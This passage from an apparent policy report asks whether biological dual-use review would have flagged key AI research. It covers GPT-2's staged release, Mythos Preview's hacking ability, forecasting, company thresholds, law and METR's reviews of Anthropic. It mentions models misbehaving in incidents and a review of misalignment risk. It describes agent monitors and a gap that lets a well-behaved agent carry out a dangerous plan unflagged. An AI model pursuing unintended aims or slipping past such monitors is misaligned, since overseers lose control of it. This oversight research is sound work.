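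An agency could evaluate reviews in private, but it would be judging its own work. Each university's committee sees only a few cases. A committee that flags ten times as many projects as others might be too cautious or might review riskier work, and it can't find out which without comparing cases with other committees. Some details would have to stay secret for security, but that doesn't justify withholding totals or the results of having independent reviewers reread cases.

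Reviewers could also test some of their forecasts within a few years by checking whether approved experiments produced the traits they were worried about, though they can rarely learn whether a project would have led to a catastrophe. Suppose reviewers gave each of 200 approved projects a 10 per cent chance of making a microbe resistant to a drug. If the forecasts were accurate, about 20 projects would do so. If 40 did, the reviewers would know they were underestimating this risk. Researchers can score forecasts of an AI model's abilities in a similar way once the model exists.

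Even a complete record of official reviews would leave out decisions that scientists make alone. Rappert cites a 2007 survey in which nearly one in six American life scientists said they had changed their research or how they communicated it because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and people who had thought about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Still, the survey suggests that scientists alter far more work on their own than reviewers flag.

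Records of accidents would improve forecasts too. Ritterson and Casagrande recommend a national system, modelled on aviation's, that lets staff report mistakes and near misses without blame. The United States set up the aviation system after a 1974 crash near Washington killed 92 people. Weeks earlier, another airline had nearly had the same accident and warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. NSABB recommended a similar database for laboratories in 2016, but the White House guidance that followed did not address it. Many institutions are reluctant to share their incidents because they fear that reporting more will make them look less safe.

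## Would the biologists' tests have picked out the AI research that mattered?

Reviewers in the life sciences seldom find out whether they were right. AI offers a better test because developers went ahead with almost everything, so we can check whether the biologists' rules would have flagged the early work that led to dangerous abilities.

AI models now clearly have at least one dangerous ability. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and often write working programs to exploit them. Anthropic restricted the model to vetted partners for this reason. Such models came from a decade of research on better designs, larger scale and new training methods, and very little of that research was about hacking.

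### Translating the rules

Taken literally, the American rules would have covered none of the AI research that mattered. They apply to pathogens and toxins, and the policy of July 2026 exempts most purely computational research. A fair test requires an AI equivalent of these rules.

A list-based rule for AI would cover named kinds of project, such as building programs that write malware or design weapons. An outcome rule would cover work that is meant to produce certain harmful results or carries a substantial risk of them, such as making it much easier to break into computers, deceive people on a large scale or build weapons. Under the "reasonably anticipated" standard from the P3CO framework, reviewers would judge the work by what a knowledgeable person would have expected at the time.

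Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote NSABB's seven categories for generative AI. In their version, disrupting immunity becomes outpacing countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking. Resistance to treatment or detection becomes unpredictable or undetectable behaviour, and their example is the unplanned abilities of large language models in general. Every large language model would fit that category, so it can't help a reviewer choose between projects.

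### Four papers that a reviewer might have seen

In June 2017, eight researchers working at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models. A transformer processes the words of a passage in parallel and learns how much each word bears on the others. The team tested it mainly on translation, where it beat the best earlier systems after three and a half days of training on eight chips. They hoped to try it on images, audio and video next.

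None of the three rules would have flagged a better translation program. With hindsight, the important result was the low cost of training, because a design that runs in parallel can be made very large. But many researchers were trying to make training cheaper. The conference that accepted the paper received more than 3,000 submissions that year, and a rule loose enough to catch this paper would have caught hundreds of others.

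The scaling laws paper of January 2020, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, contained no new system at all. It reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly as developers use more data, larger models and more computing power. For computing power C, used efficiently, the relationship was roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

so ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, which told developers that a much larger investment would very probably buy a better model.

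A list would have missed this paper, and so would an outcome rule, because the paper reported prediction errors rather than a dangerous capability such as hacking. The "reasonably anticipated" standard would have done a little better. A knowledgeable reader could have expected much more capable models within a few years, but couldn't have told from the paper what a model with 11 per cent less loss would be able to do.

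Training models to reason came next. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025. During training, a model writes out its working and receives a reward when the final answer is right. This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, and it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. One of DeepSeek's models improved from 15.6 to 71 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition during this training.

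No list of dangerous projects would include school mathematics. An outcome rule might have caught the programming half, because a model that gets better at working through long programming problems should also get better at finding flaws in other people's programs. But a reviewer who relied on tests of the finished model would have been reassured, because OpenAI's testers rated o1's cybersecurity risk "low".

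The toxic-molecule report of 2022 is the easiest of the five to judge. It came from the drug company whose researchers had never thought about misuse until a security conference invited them. To prepare, they used their drug-discovery model to look for poisons. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and many new molecules that it predicted to be at least as toxic. Nobody made any of them, and turning one into a weapon would take skills and materials that the model did not supply.

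Any of the three rules would have flagged that exercise, but none would have flagged the years of ordinary work that made it possible, in which the company trained models to recognise toxic molecules so that it could avoid them.

| Research | List of named projects | Outcome rule | "Reasonably anticipated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | No | No | No |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Only if the list named text generators | Yes, for deception | Misuse yes, serious harm doubtful |
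| Scaling laws, 2020 | No | No | Better models yes, particular dangers no |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone had asked the question |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning, 2024–25 | No | Perhaps, through programming | Probably, for some gain in hacking |

The rules work best on the paper with the narrowest purpose and worst on the paper that almost every later system depends on. These verdicts are also generous to the rules, since it is easy to call a danger foreseeable after it has appeared, as the two Canberra immunologists did with mousepox.

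*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence of how researchers judged the risks beforehand. In its survey, run in the spring of 2022, people who work on language technology rated how open their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Applications scored 4.3 on average, while machine-learning methods for language, the area closest to the transformer and to new ways of training, scored 3.2. This gap is what one would expect if people judge danger by how close a project is to its use, but it is suggestive at best, because only 48 people completed the survey and an area needed just three answers to be included.

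The most common method among respondents who tried to prevent misuse was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. One favoured "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised". This approach is sensible for an individual, but researchers who want their methods to generalise can't use it.

### GPT-2 and the fear of machine-written text

GPT-2's developers raised the alarm about it themselves. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described GPT-2 as a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, but it wrote coherent paragraphs and set records on seven of eight language-modelling tests without training on the tests' own data.

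OpenAI feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It withheld the full model, the training code and the data, and released a version less than a tenth of the size. In its announcement, OpenAI compared the decision to debates over publication in biotechnology, called it an experiment, and admitted that other researchers could already reproduce the work.

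OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, so that it and its partners could study each one before the next came out. According to its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it also watched for misuse and found people discussing ways to misuse the model, but no direct case of it.

| 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
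| February | 124 million parameters | Fears of misuse; full model withheld |
| May | 355 million | Larger versions shared with partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse |

Some of the findings supported the original fear. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*, though a person had picked out the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

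Machine-written text was also hard to detect. By November OpenAI had a program that caught about 95 per cent of GPT-2's text, but the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If a machine wrote one post in 100 and the detector misclassified 5 per cent of both human and machine posts, people would have written about 84 per cent of the posts it flagged.

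OpenAI finished the release because the last step seemed to add little. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. Other groups had already published larger models by then, and OpenAI said it completed the plan partly to give other developers a full test case.

Reactions had been hostile from the start. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a popular AI programming library, was among those who called withholding the model an irresponsible publicity stunt, and that outsiders could not fully check the results. The digital-rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted a staged release for its own model, applauded the idea but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

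Five years later, Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director, reviewed the predictions in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He found that every misuse on the list had happened, mostly with much better systems released years later, and that the effects had been milder than he expected. Producing low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed, was probably the most disruptive use. He thinks the team went wrong by imagining what a group as skilled as OpenAI could do with the model. Misuse spread when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let anyone use the technology.

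The alarm over GPT-2 therefore looks false as a judgement about the model itself, but it was largely right about where the research was heading. Biological reviewers usually assess one organism, so these two judgements seldom differ. In AI they do, because the first model to show an ability is often too weak to do much harm, but its successors use the same method.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI held back GPT-2 in the hope of gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It gained nine months at most. Clark suspects that withholding the model encouraged replications, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimates that training GPT-2 cost at most about $100,000 in 2019 and at most about $500 in 2024, and concludes that nobody can control a technology that becomes so much cheaper so quickly.

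*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommend staged release but it can fail quickly. Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked within 12 days.

### One improvement, many uses

Mythos Preview's hacking ability would have been very hard to spot in a research plan because, by Anthropic's account, it came from the model's general skill with software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* calls the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability". A model that understands complex programs well enough to change them can also find their weak points. SecurityWeek points out that the company does not develop AI specifically for cybersecurity, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's skills came from training in programming, reasoning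 and working independently.

A proposal to make a model better at programming would have an aim that millions of people welcome, but the skills for repairing software can't be separated from those for attacking it. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) considered reviewing AI projects at the start, as ethics boards do in medicine, and saw the same difficulty. They still thought early review might identify some lines of research that were not worth pursuing.

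The ability also depends on decisions made after the research. The transformer needed far more computing power before it could do anything alarming. Reasoning models became much more useful when developers let them run programs, search files and try again after a mistake. A reviewer in 2017 would have had to predict the transformer's merits as well as the scale and tools that other teams, with other budgets, would later give it.

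The hacking ability Anthropic found had not built up unnoticed over many years, either. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-step attacks in controlled tests, whereas two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

### Elicitation lags behind training

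A model that fails a test with a minimal set-up may pass with a better one, and testers usually keep improving the set-up for months after training.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, its public account of the model's tests, contains an example. In one task, a model has to make a piece of code run as fast as possible. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made the code 190 times faster with the standard software around it and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Anthropic equates a 200-fold gain with eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold gain with 40 hours, so changing the software took the same model from just under a day's work to more than a week's.

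Outside testers found the same issue with Mythos Preview. They gave it an unpublished research problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five main insights. But they had too little time to let it run many experiments, so Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound.

Tests can also be too easy. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), no public benchmark for writing exploits was difficult enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it. On one older set of 35 security challenges, the model succeeded at every attempt, so its score couldn't show how far its ability exceeded the test.

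Older models may already have had some of the capabilities that seemed new. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. In April 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed 142 per cent more serious flaws than in the previous year's baseline, and in May 262 per cent more. A better model could explain the increase, but so could up to $100 million in free use, which let companies search far harder than before.

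Epoch AI, a research group, leans towards thinking that earlier models were already very good at finding software flaws. The developers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found them only one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. A start-up also claims that small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. If so, anyone with those models already had part of the dangerous ability, and only money and effort were missing. The evidence of a real jump is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

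### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described "emergent" abilities, which larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For a while it seemed that such jumps might be impossible to predict even in principle. If that were generally true, early review of AI research would be hopeless, since any increase in scale could bring unforeseen abilities.

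In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. They found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. When they used smoother measures, improvement often looked gradual.

If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, that chance rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Someone who scored only completed tasks would see almost no success and then a sudden jump, even though scoring each step would show steady progress.

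Both groups were partly right. Partial scores are better for forecasting because they show improvement before the first complete success. But a break-in that fails at the ninth of ten steps usually does no damage, so the harm may still arrive suddenly. Anyone watching a dangerous ability should therefore measure progress on the individual steps instead of waiting for a complete attack, though this helps only if somebody knows beforehand which ability to watch.

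### How large are the forecasting errors?

By 2025 several groups had enough data to draw trend lines, and Mythos Preview gave them a hard test.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score and fitted a straight line to the results since early 2025. The benchmarks mostly measure how well models write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

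The AI Security Institute instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for cybersecurity tasks. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder. The institute could not yet tell whether their results marked a new trend or a single jump.

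If a model can handle one-hour tasks now, a doubling time of 8 months implies eight-hour tasks in two years, while the revised figure of 4.7 months implies tasks of about 34 hours. A funder judging a two-year project would have raised its forecast more than fourfold in three months, and the higher forecast was still too low.

Forecasts of general ability were also too low. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index and found that it had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the data into earlier and later periods. The company warns that the estimate for Mythos Preview is very uncertain, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to test it.

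Forecasts that miss by several months are respectable for a technology that changes this fast, and much better than the guesses of 2019. But these methods need a series of models that already show the ability to some degree. Epoch AI's trend line starts in early 2025, after models could already solve some security exercises, and forecasters had no such trend to extend in 2017 or 2020.

A trend also describes the whole field, so a reviewer who knows that exploitation skills double every few months still can't tell which of 50 proposals will contribute. When one project does break the trend, the people who carried it out are the most likely to know. Anthropic interviewed its staff and traced the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to particular advances by human researchers. It has not published what those advances were, because the details are sensitive, but it has told outside reviewers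 more.

### Signals at the research stage

Some warning signs were visible early. GPT-2 did well on tests it had not trained for, which showed that one method could produce many abilities. OpenAI already expected more computing power and data to improve it further. Clark recalls that the team, which had begun its work on scaling laws, foresaw all the successors to GPT-2 that scale would make possible. By 2024 it was clear that developers were training models heavily on programming, and hacking is largely a kind of programming.

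A reviewer who knew these things could reasonably have expected broader abilities in 2019 and better hacking from reasoning models in 2024. It would have been much harder to predict what the transformer would lead to. "Attention Is All You Need" showed that the transformer translated well and took little compute to train, but the rest depended on what others would do with it.

But breadth, steady gains from scale and training in a useful skill are also features of successful general-purpose research. These features identify work that will matter, for good or ill, and would have flagged most of the best research of the past decade. The timing and seriousness of the harm were much harder to predict. Clark, who was right about the kinds of misuse, concludes that people in his field have "a poor record" of predicting when such things will happen, on what scale and how badly.

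The most useful of these signals is how close a trained skill is to a harmful one, because it at least identifies a danger that someone can test for. A reviewer who noticed in 2024 that better programmers make better hackers could not have predicted when a model like Mythos Preview would arrive, but could have asked for harder hacking tests two years before Anthropic found the existing ones too easy.

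## What early review does AI research get today?

AI research gets some early review, but most enforceable rules apply only once a model exists. A Stanford researcher who applies for a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars for an AI project may have to explain to a panel how the project could harm society. In the United States and the European Union, a company needs no outside approval to start training a general-purpose model, even if it plans to spend a thousand times as much.

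### Research proposals

University ethics boards usually consider harm to a study's participants, not harm its results might cause other people. Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill that gap, starting with grants from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The institute releases no money until applicants have completed the review.

Applicants write a statement of what could go wrong, who could be harmed and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines then points out risks they have missed and questions whether their precautions would work. If no feasible precaution is enough, the panel tells the funder that the benefits do not seem to outweigh the risks. By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, an average of roughly $400,000 each, according to Stanford HAI (2024).

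The review seems to change some projects. After the first year, which covered 41 proposals, 58 per cent of the researchers who answered a survey said the review had influenced their design. The survey was small, and researchers who may apply to the institute again have a reason to answer favourably.

In a more persuasive case, a Stanford team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the application form made the team realise that someone could use its tool to develop poisons. The team promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger precautions. The team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found existing guidelines inadequate and returned to the panel, which began developing its own guidance. The team thought about misuse before building its tool, unlike the drug company behind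 the toxic-molecule report of 2022.

The panel flagged a risk of deliberate misuse in 61 per cent of the institute's projects and a risk of bias in 80 per cent. A funder can't use flags this common to identify the few dangerous projects. But as with the Fink report's seven experiments, a flag usually leads only to a discussion, so a false alarm does little harm.

General-purpose research is harder to review. The Stanford group found it more productive to examine a technology in the setting where people will use it than to examine the technology itself. For example, when one team proposed an AI tool for diagnosing cancer, the panel could ask whether insurers might use it to deny claims. Work on training methods has no specific setting of use to examine, and most of it takes place in companies that do not need Stanford's funding.

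Public funders have similar checks. The US National Science Foundation asks applicants how their work could benefit society. In 2024 it sought advice on also asking about ethical and security risks, and the Stanford group suggested that it ask how the work could do harm. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI. Officials can then attach conditions to the grant or refuse it.

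### Publication

In 2020 the AI conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the wider effects of their work. A year later it moved this requirement into a checklist. If a technical reviewer flags a paper, ethics reviewers comment on it and the programme chairs decide what to do. The chairs can ask for changes or reject the paper, but by then the authors have finished the research, as with the bird flu papers, and have often posted it online.

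Companies also decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for nine months, and in 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, design or training method, citing both safety and competition. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months, largely to protect its lead. Such secrecy may slow the spread of a dangerous method, but it doesn't stop the company that discovered the method from using it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety.

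### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra precautions. Most thresholds concern help with weapons or cyberattacks, which testers look for in a trained model. All three companies also have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) describes Anthropic's latest version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

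| Framework | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | What the company attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Assessment in its periodic risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
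| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress is substantially faster than in the past because of AI, or AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI | Safety review before release and before large-scale internal use |

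In each case the company judges its own model, and its leaders decide what to do. OpenAI's "Critical" level is the only one in the table with a commitment to halt development. It applies once a model can do the research by itself, which is after researchers have finished the work that gave the model this ability.

These frameworks cover some models that the public never sees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before the company uses a model internally. The most capable model in the report was available only to Anthropic's staff. Covering such models matters because a model can speed up research without being released.

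The promises have also become weaker in one respect. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained that Anthropic's current policy drops its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei has a point, since a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But a threshold that leads only to another assessment is much closer to the Fink committee's discussion among colleagues than to a funding ban.

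Companies have sometimes intervened in training anyway. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety in 2026. They were responding to a series of incidents in which models had misbehaved, not to a forecast.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

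The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, as well as models built solely for scientific research. A recital, which helps courts interpret the Act, suggests the duties do not apply to a developer's purely internal use of its own model if that use is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue over whether using a model to help build the next product meets those conditions.

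One duty does apply to planned work. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long before a large training run ends, so they will often know in advance. But they don't have to wait for the Commission's permission. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, adds risk assessments at set points during development.

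California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering internal research. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or have started training one and intend to use that many. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models inside the company. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for such companies, and the law gives it no power to stop a training run.

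The companies write these frameworks themselves. Calvin objected that the framework Anthropic adopted to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal use, and Amodei again defended the flexibility. California may therefore learn a good deal about how companies use unreleased models without the law changing their behavior much.

Other states have done less about early review. New York has passed a law similar to California's, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Texas bans people from developing AI with the intention of encouraging violence, self-harm or crime. The ban applies before release, but developers improving a general-purpose model don't have that intention. Federal law could also override some of these state rules. Calvin's complaints included a draft bill, which Anthropic shared with Congress, that would override significant parts of state law.

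Like lists of pathogens, computing thresholds are easy to check but don't depend on what the research is about. Training the larger of the two transformers in the 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the EU threshold is more than 400,000 times higher. A new training method that researchers first try on a small model would fall outside both laws until somebody used it at scale, however important it later became.

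### Computational biology under the July 2026 policy

The US life-science policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including AI research, even if scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of that research.

Computational work loses its exemption only if it involves an "entity of concern", a category that covers research in certain foreign countries and research abroad by certain institutions or people. The same model for designing viruses could therefore be acceptable at an American university but barred from federal funding at a listed foreign institute.

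The White House science office is also to convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but the group has no role in approving or stopping projects. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that a month earlier the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined scientists in calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, because AI might lower the knowledge barriers to biological weapons.

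There is a reasonable case for leaving computation out, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone and a broad rule could cover much of modern biology. But a design can spread further and faster than a virus in a freezer. If the information itself is dangerous, reviewers who wait for a laboratory proposal will see only the scientists who apply for federal money and will miss anyone who downloads the design to misuse it.

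### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it had doubts about Anthropic's evidence.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and crude to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

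A review in October covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

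These reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not check the material behind it. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither. Even so, the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis, but it could still remove confidential information.

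METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what reviewers can learn with greater access. METR's staff interviewed Anthropic employees and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They also saw forecasts for a model that did not yet exist, which brought the assessment unusually close to reviewing research before it is dangerous. They concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

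Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. That is more open than the health department was about its P3CO reviews, but another specialist would have almost no evidence for checking whether METR interpreted the data correctly.

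METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's private report put the best estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report.

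If the uncertainty in July was similar to the range of 1.3 to 3, nobody could have known whether Anthropic was above or below 2. The company was not obviously wrong to say "not yet", but "about two" would have been more informative. That autumn, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

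In a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with the companies' permission. In its progress report that June, METR (2026) called regular assessments of a whole company more promising than judging one model just before its release. This seems right for AI that speeds up research, because most of the effect occurs inside the company. But METR depends on the companies' cooperation and can't stop a project.

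### AI's share of AI research as an early signal

Companies have also begun to publish measurements of how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of the work from a broad instruction while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.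 It did none of the work with full autonomy, but was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but the exact figure is uncertain. At least 64 per cent of the work was rated at or just above the level of collaboration, but not high enough to count as AI-led. If the rating model had scored a tenth of that work higher, Claude's share would have risen by about six percentage points. The rating model was also an Anthropic model assessing the work of other Anthropic models. Finally, a count of tasks doesn't show which ones mattered most to progress.

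The second measurement covers review during research. An automated monitor checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read roughly the 50 most urgent. These checks may catch an agent that does something it shouldn't, but they don't check for dangerous research plans, so they would not flag a well-behaved agent that was carrying one out.

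In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) added measures of agents' use, researchers' time, experiments and model ability, and described the agents' performance as uneven.

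Anthropic separately tested Claude on choosing the next step in research, which is one of the harder parts to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in real projects, Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

Cotra explains why speeding up overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling the rate of overall progress requires methods to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast, where s is the share of normal progress that comes from better methods. Methods must therefore improve 3 times as fast if s is one half, and 2.5 times as fast if it is two thirds. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing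 power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power available for experiments is unchanged, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour.

After allowing for other causes, Cotra estimates the necessary increase at 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 times today because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. The similarity of these figures is limited evidence that either is right, because METR had warned in May that people answer such surveys poorly, and a different assumption about labour and computing power would change Cotra's figure a lot.

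These measurements are useful for deciding how often to look for dangerous abilities, but none of them identifies a particular one. If the pace of progress really has doubled, a company that assesses its risks once a year now sees as much progress between assessments as it used to see in two years.

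## Which parts of biological review would work for AI research?

Biological review developed around grants, pathogens and laboratories, and most general-purpose AI research involves none of these. Some of the differences make early review of AI much harder, but a few make it easier, especially the chance to test a model repeatedly during development.

### Where AI research differs from biology

The biggest obstacle is probably funding. Most American rules for biology are conditions on federal grants, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that governments have no such control over the private companies that develop most generative AI. A copy of the P3CO framework would therefore cover university groups but miss the leading companies. To cover those companies, governments would need a law that applies regardless of who funds the research, like Canada's law on pathogens. Such a law is harder to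 pass than a grant condition, but it would cover privately funded work of the kind that escaped American review in the horsepox case.

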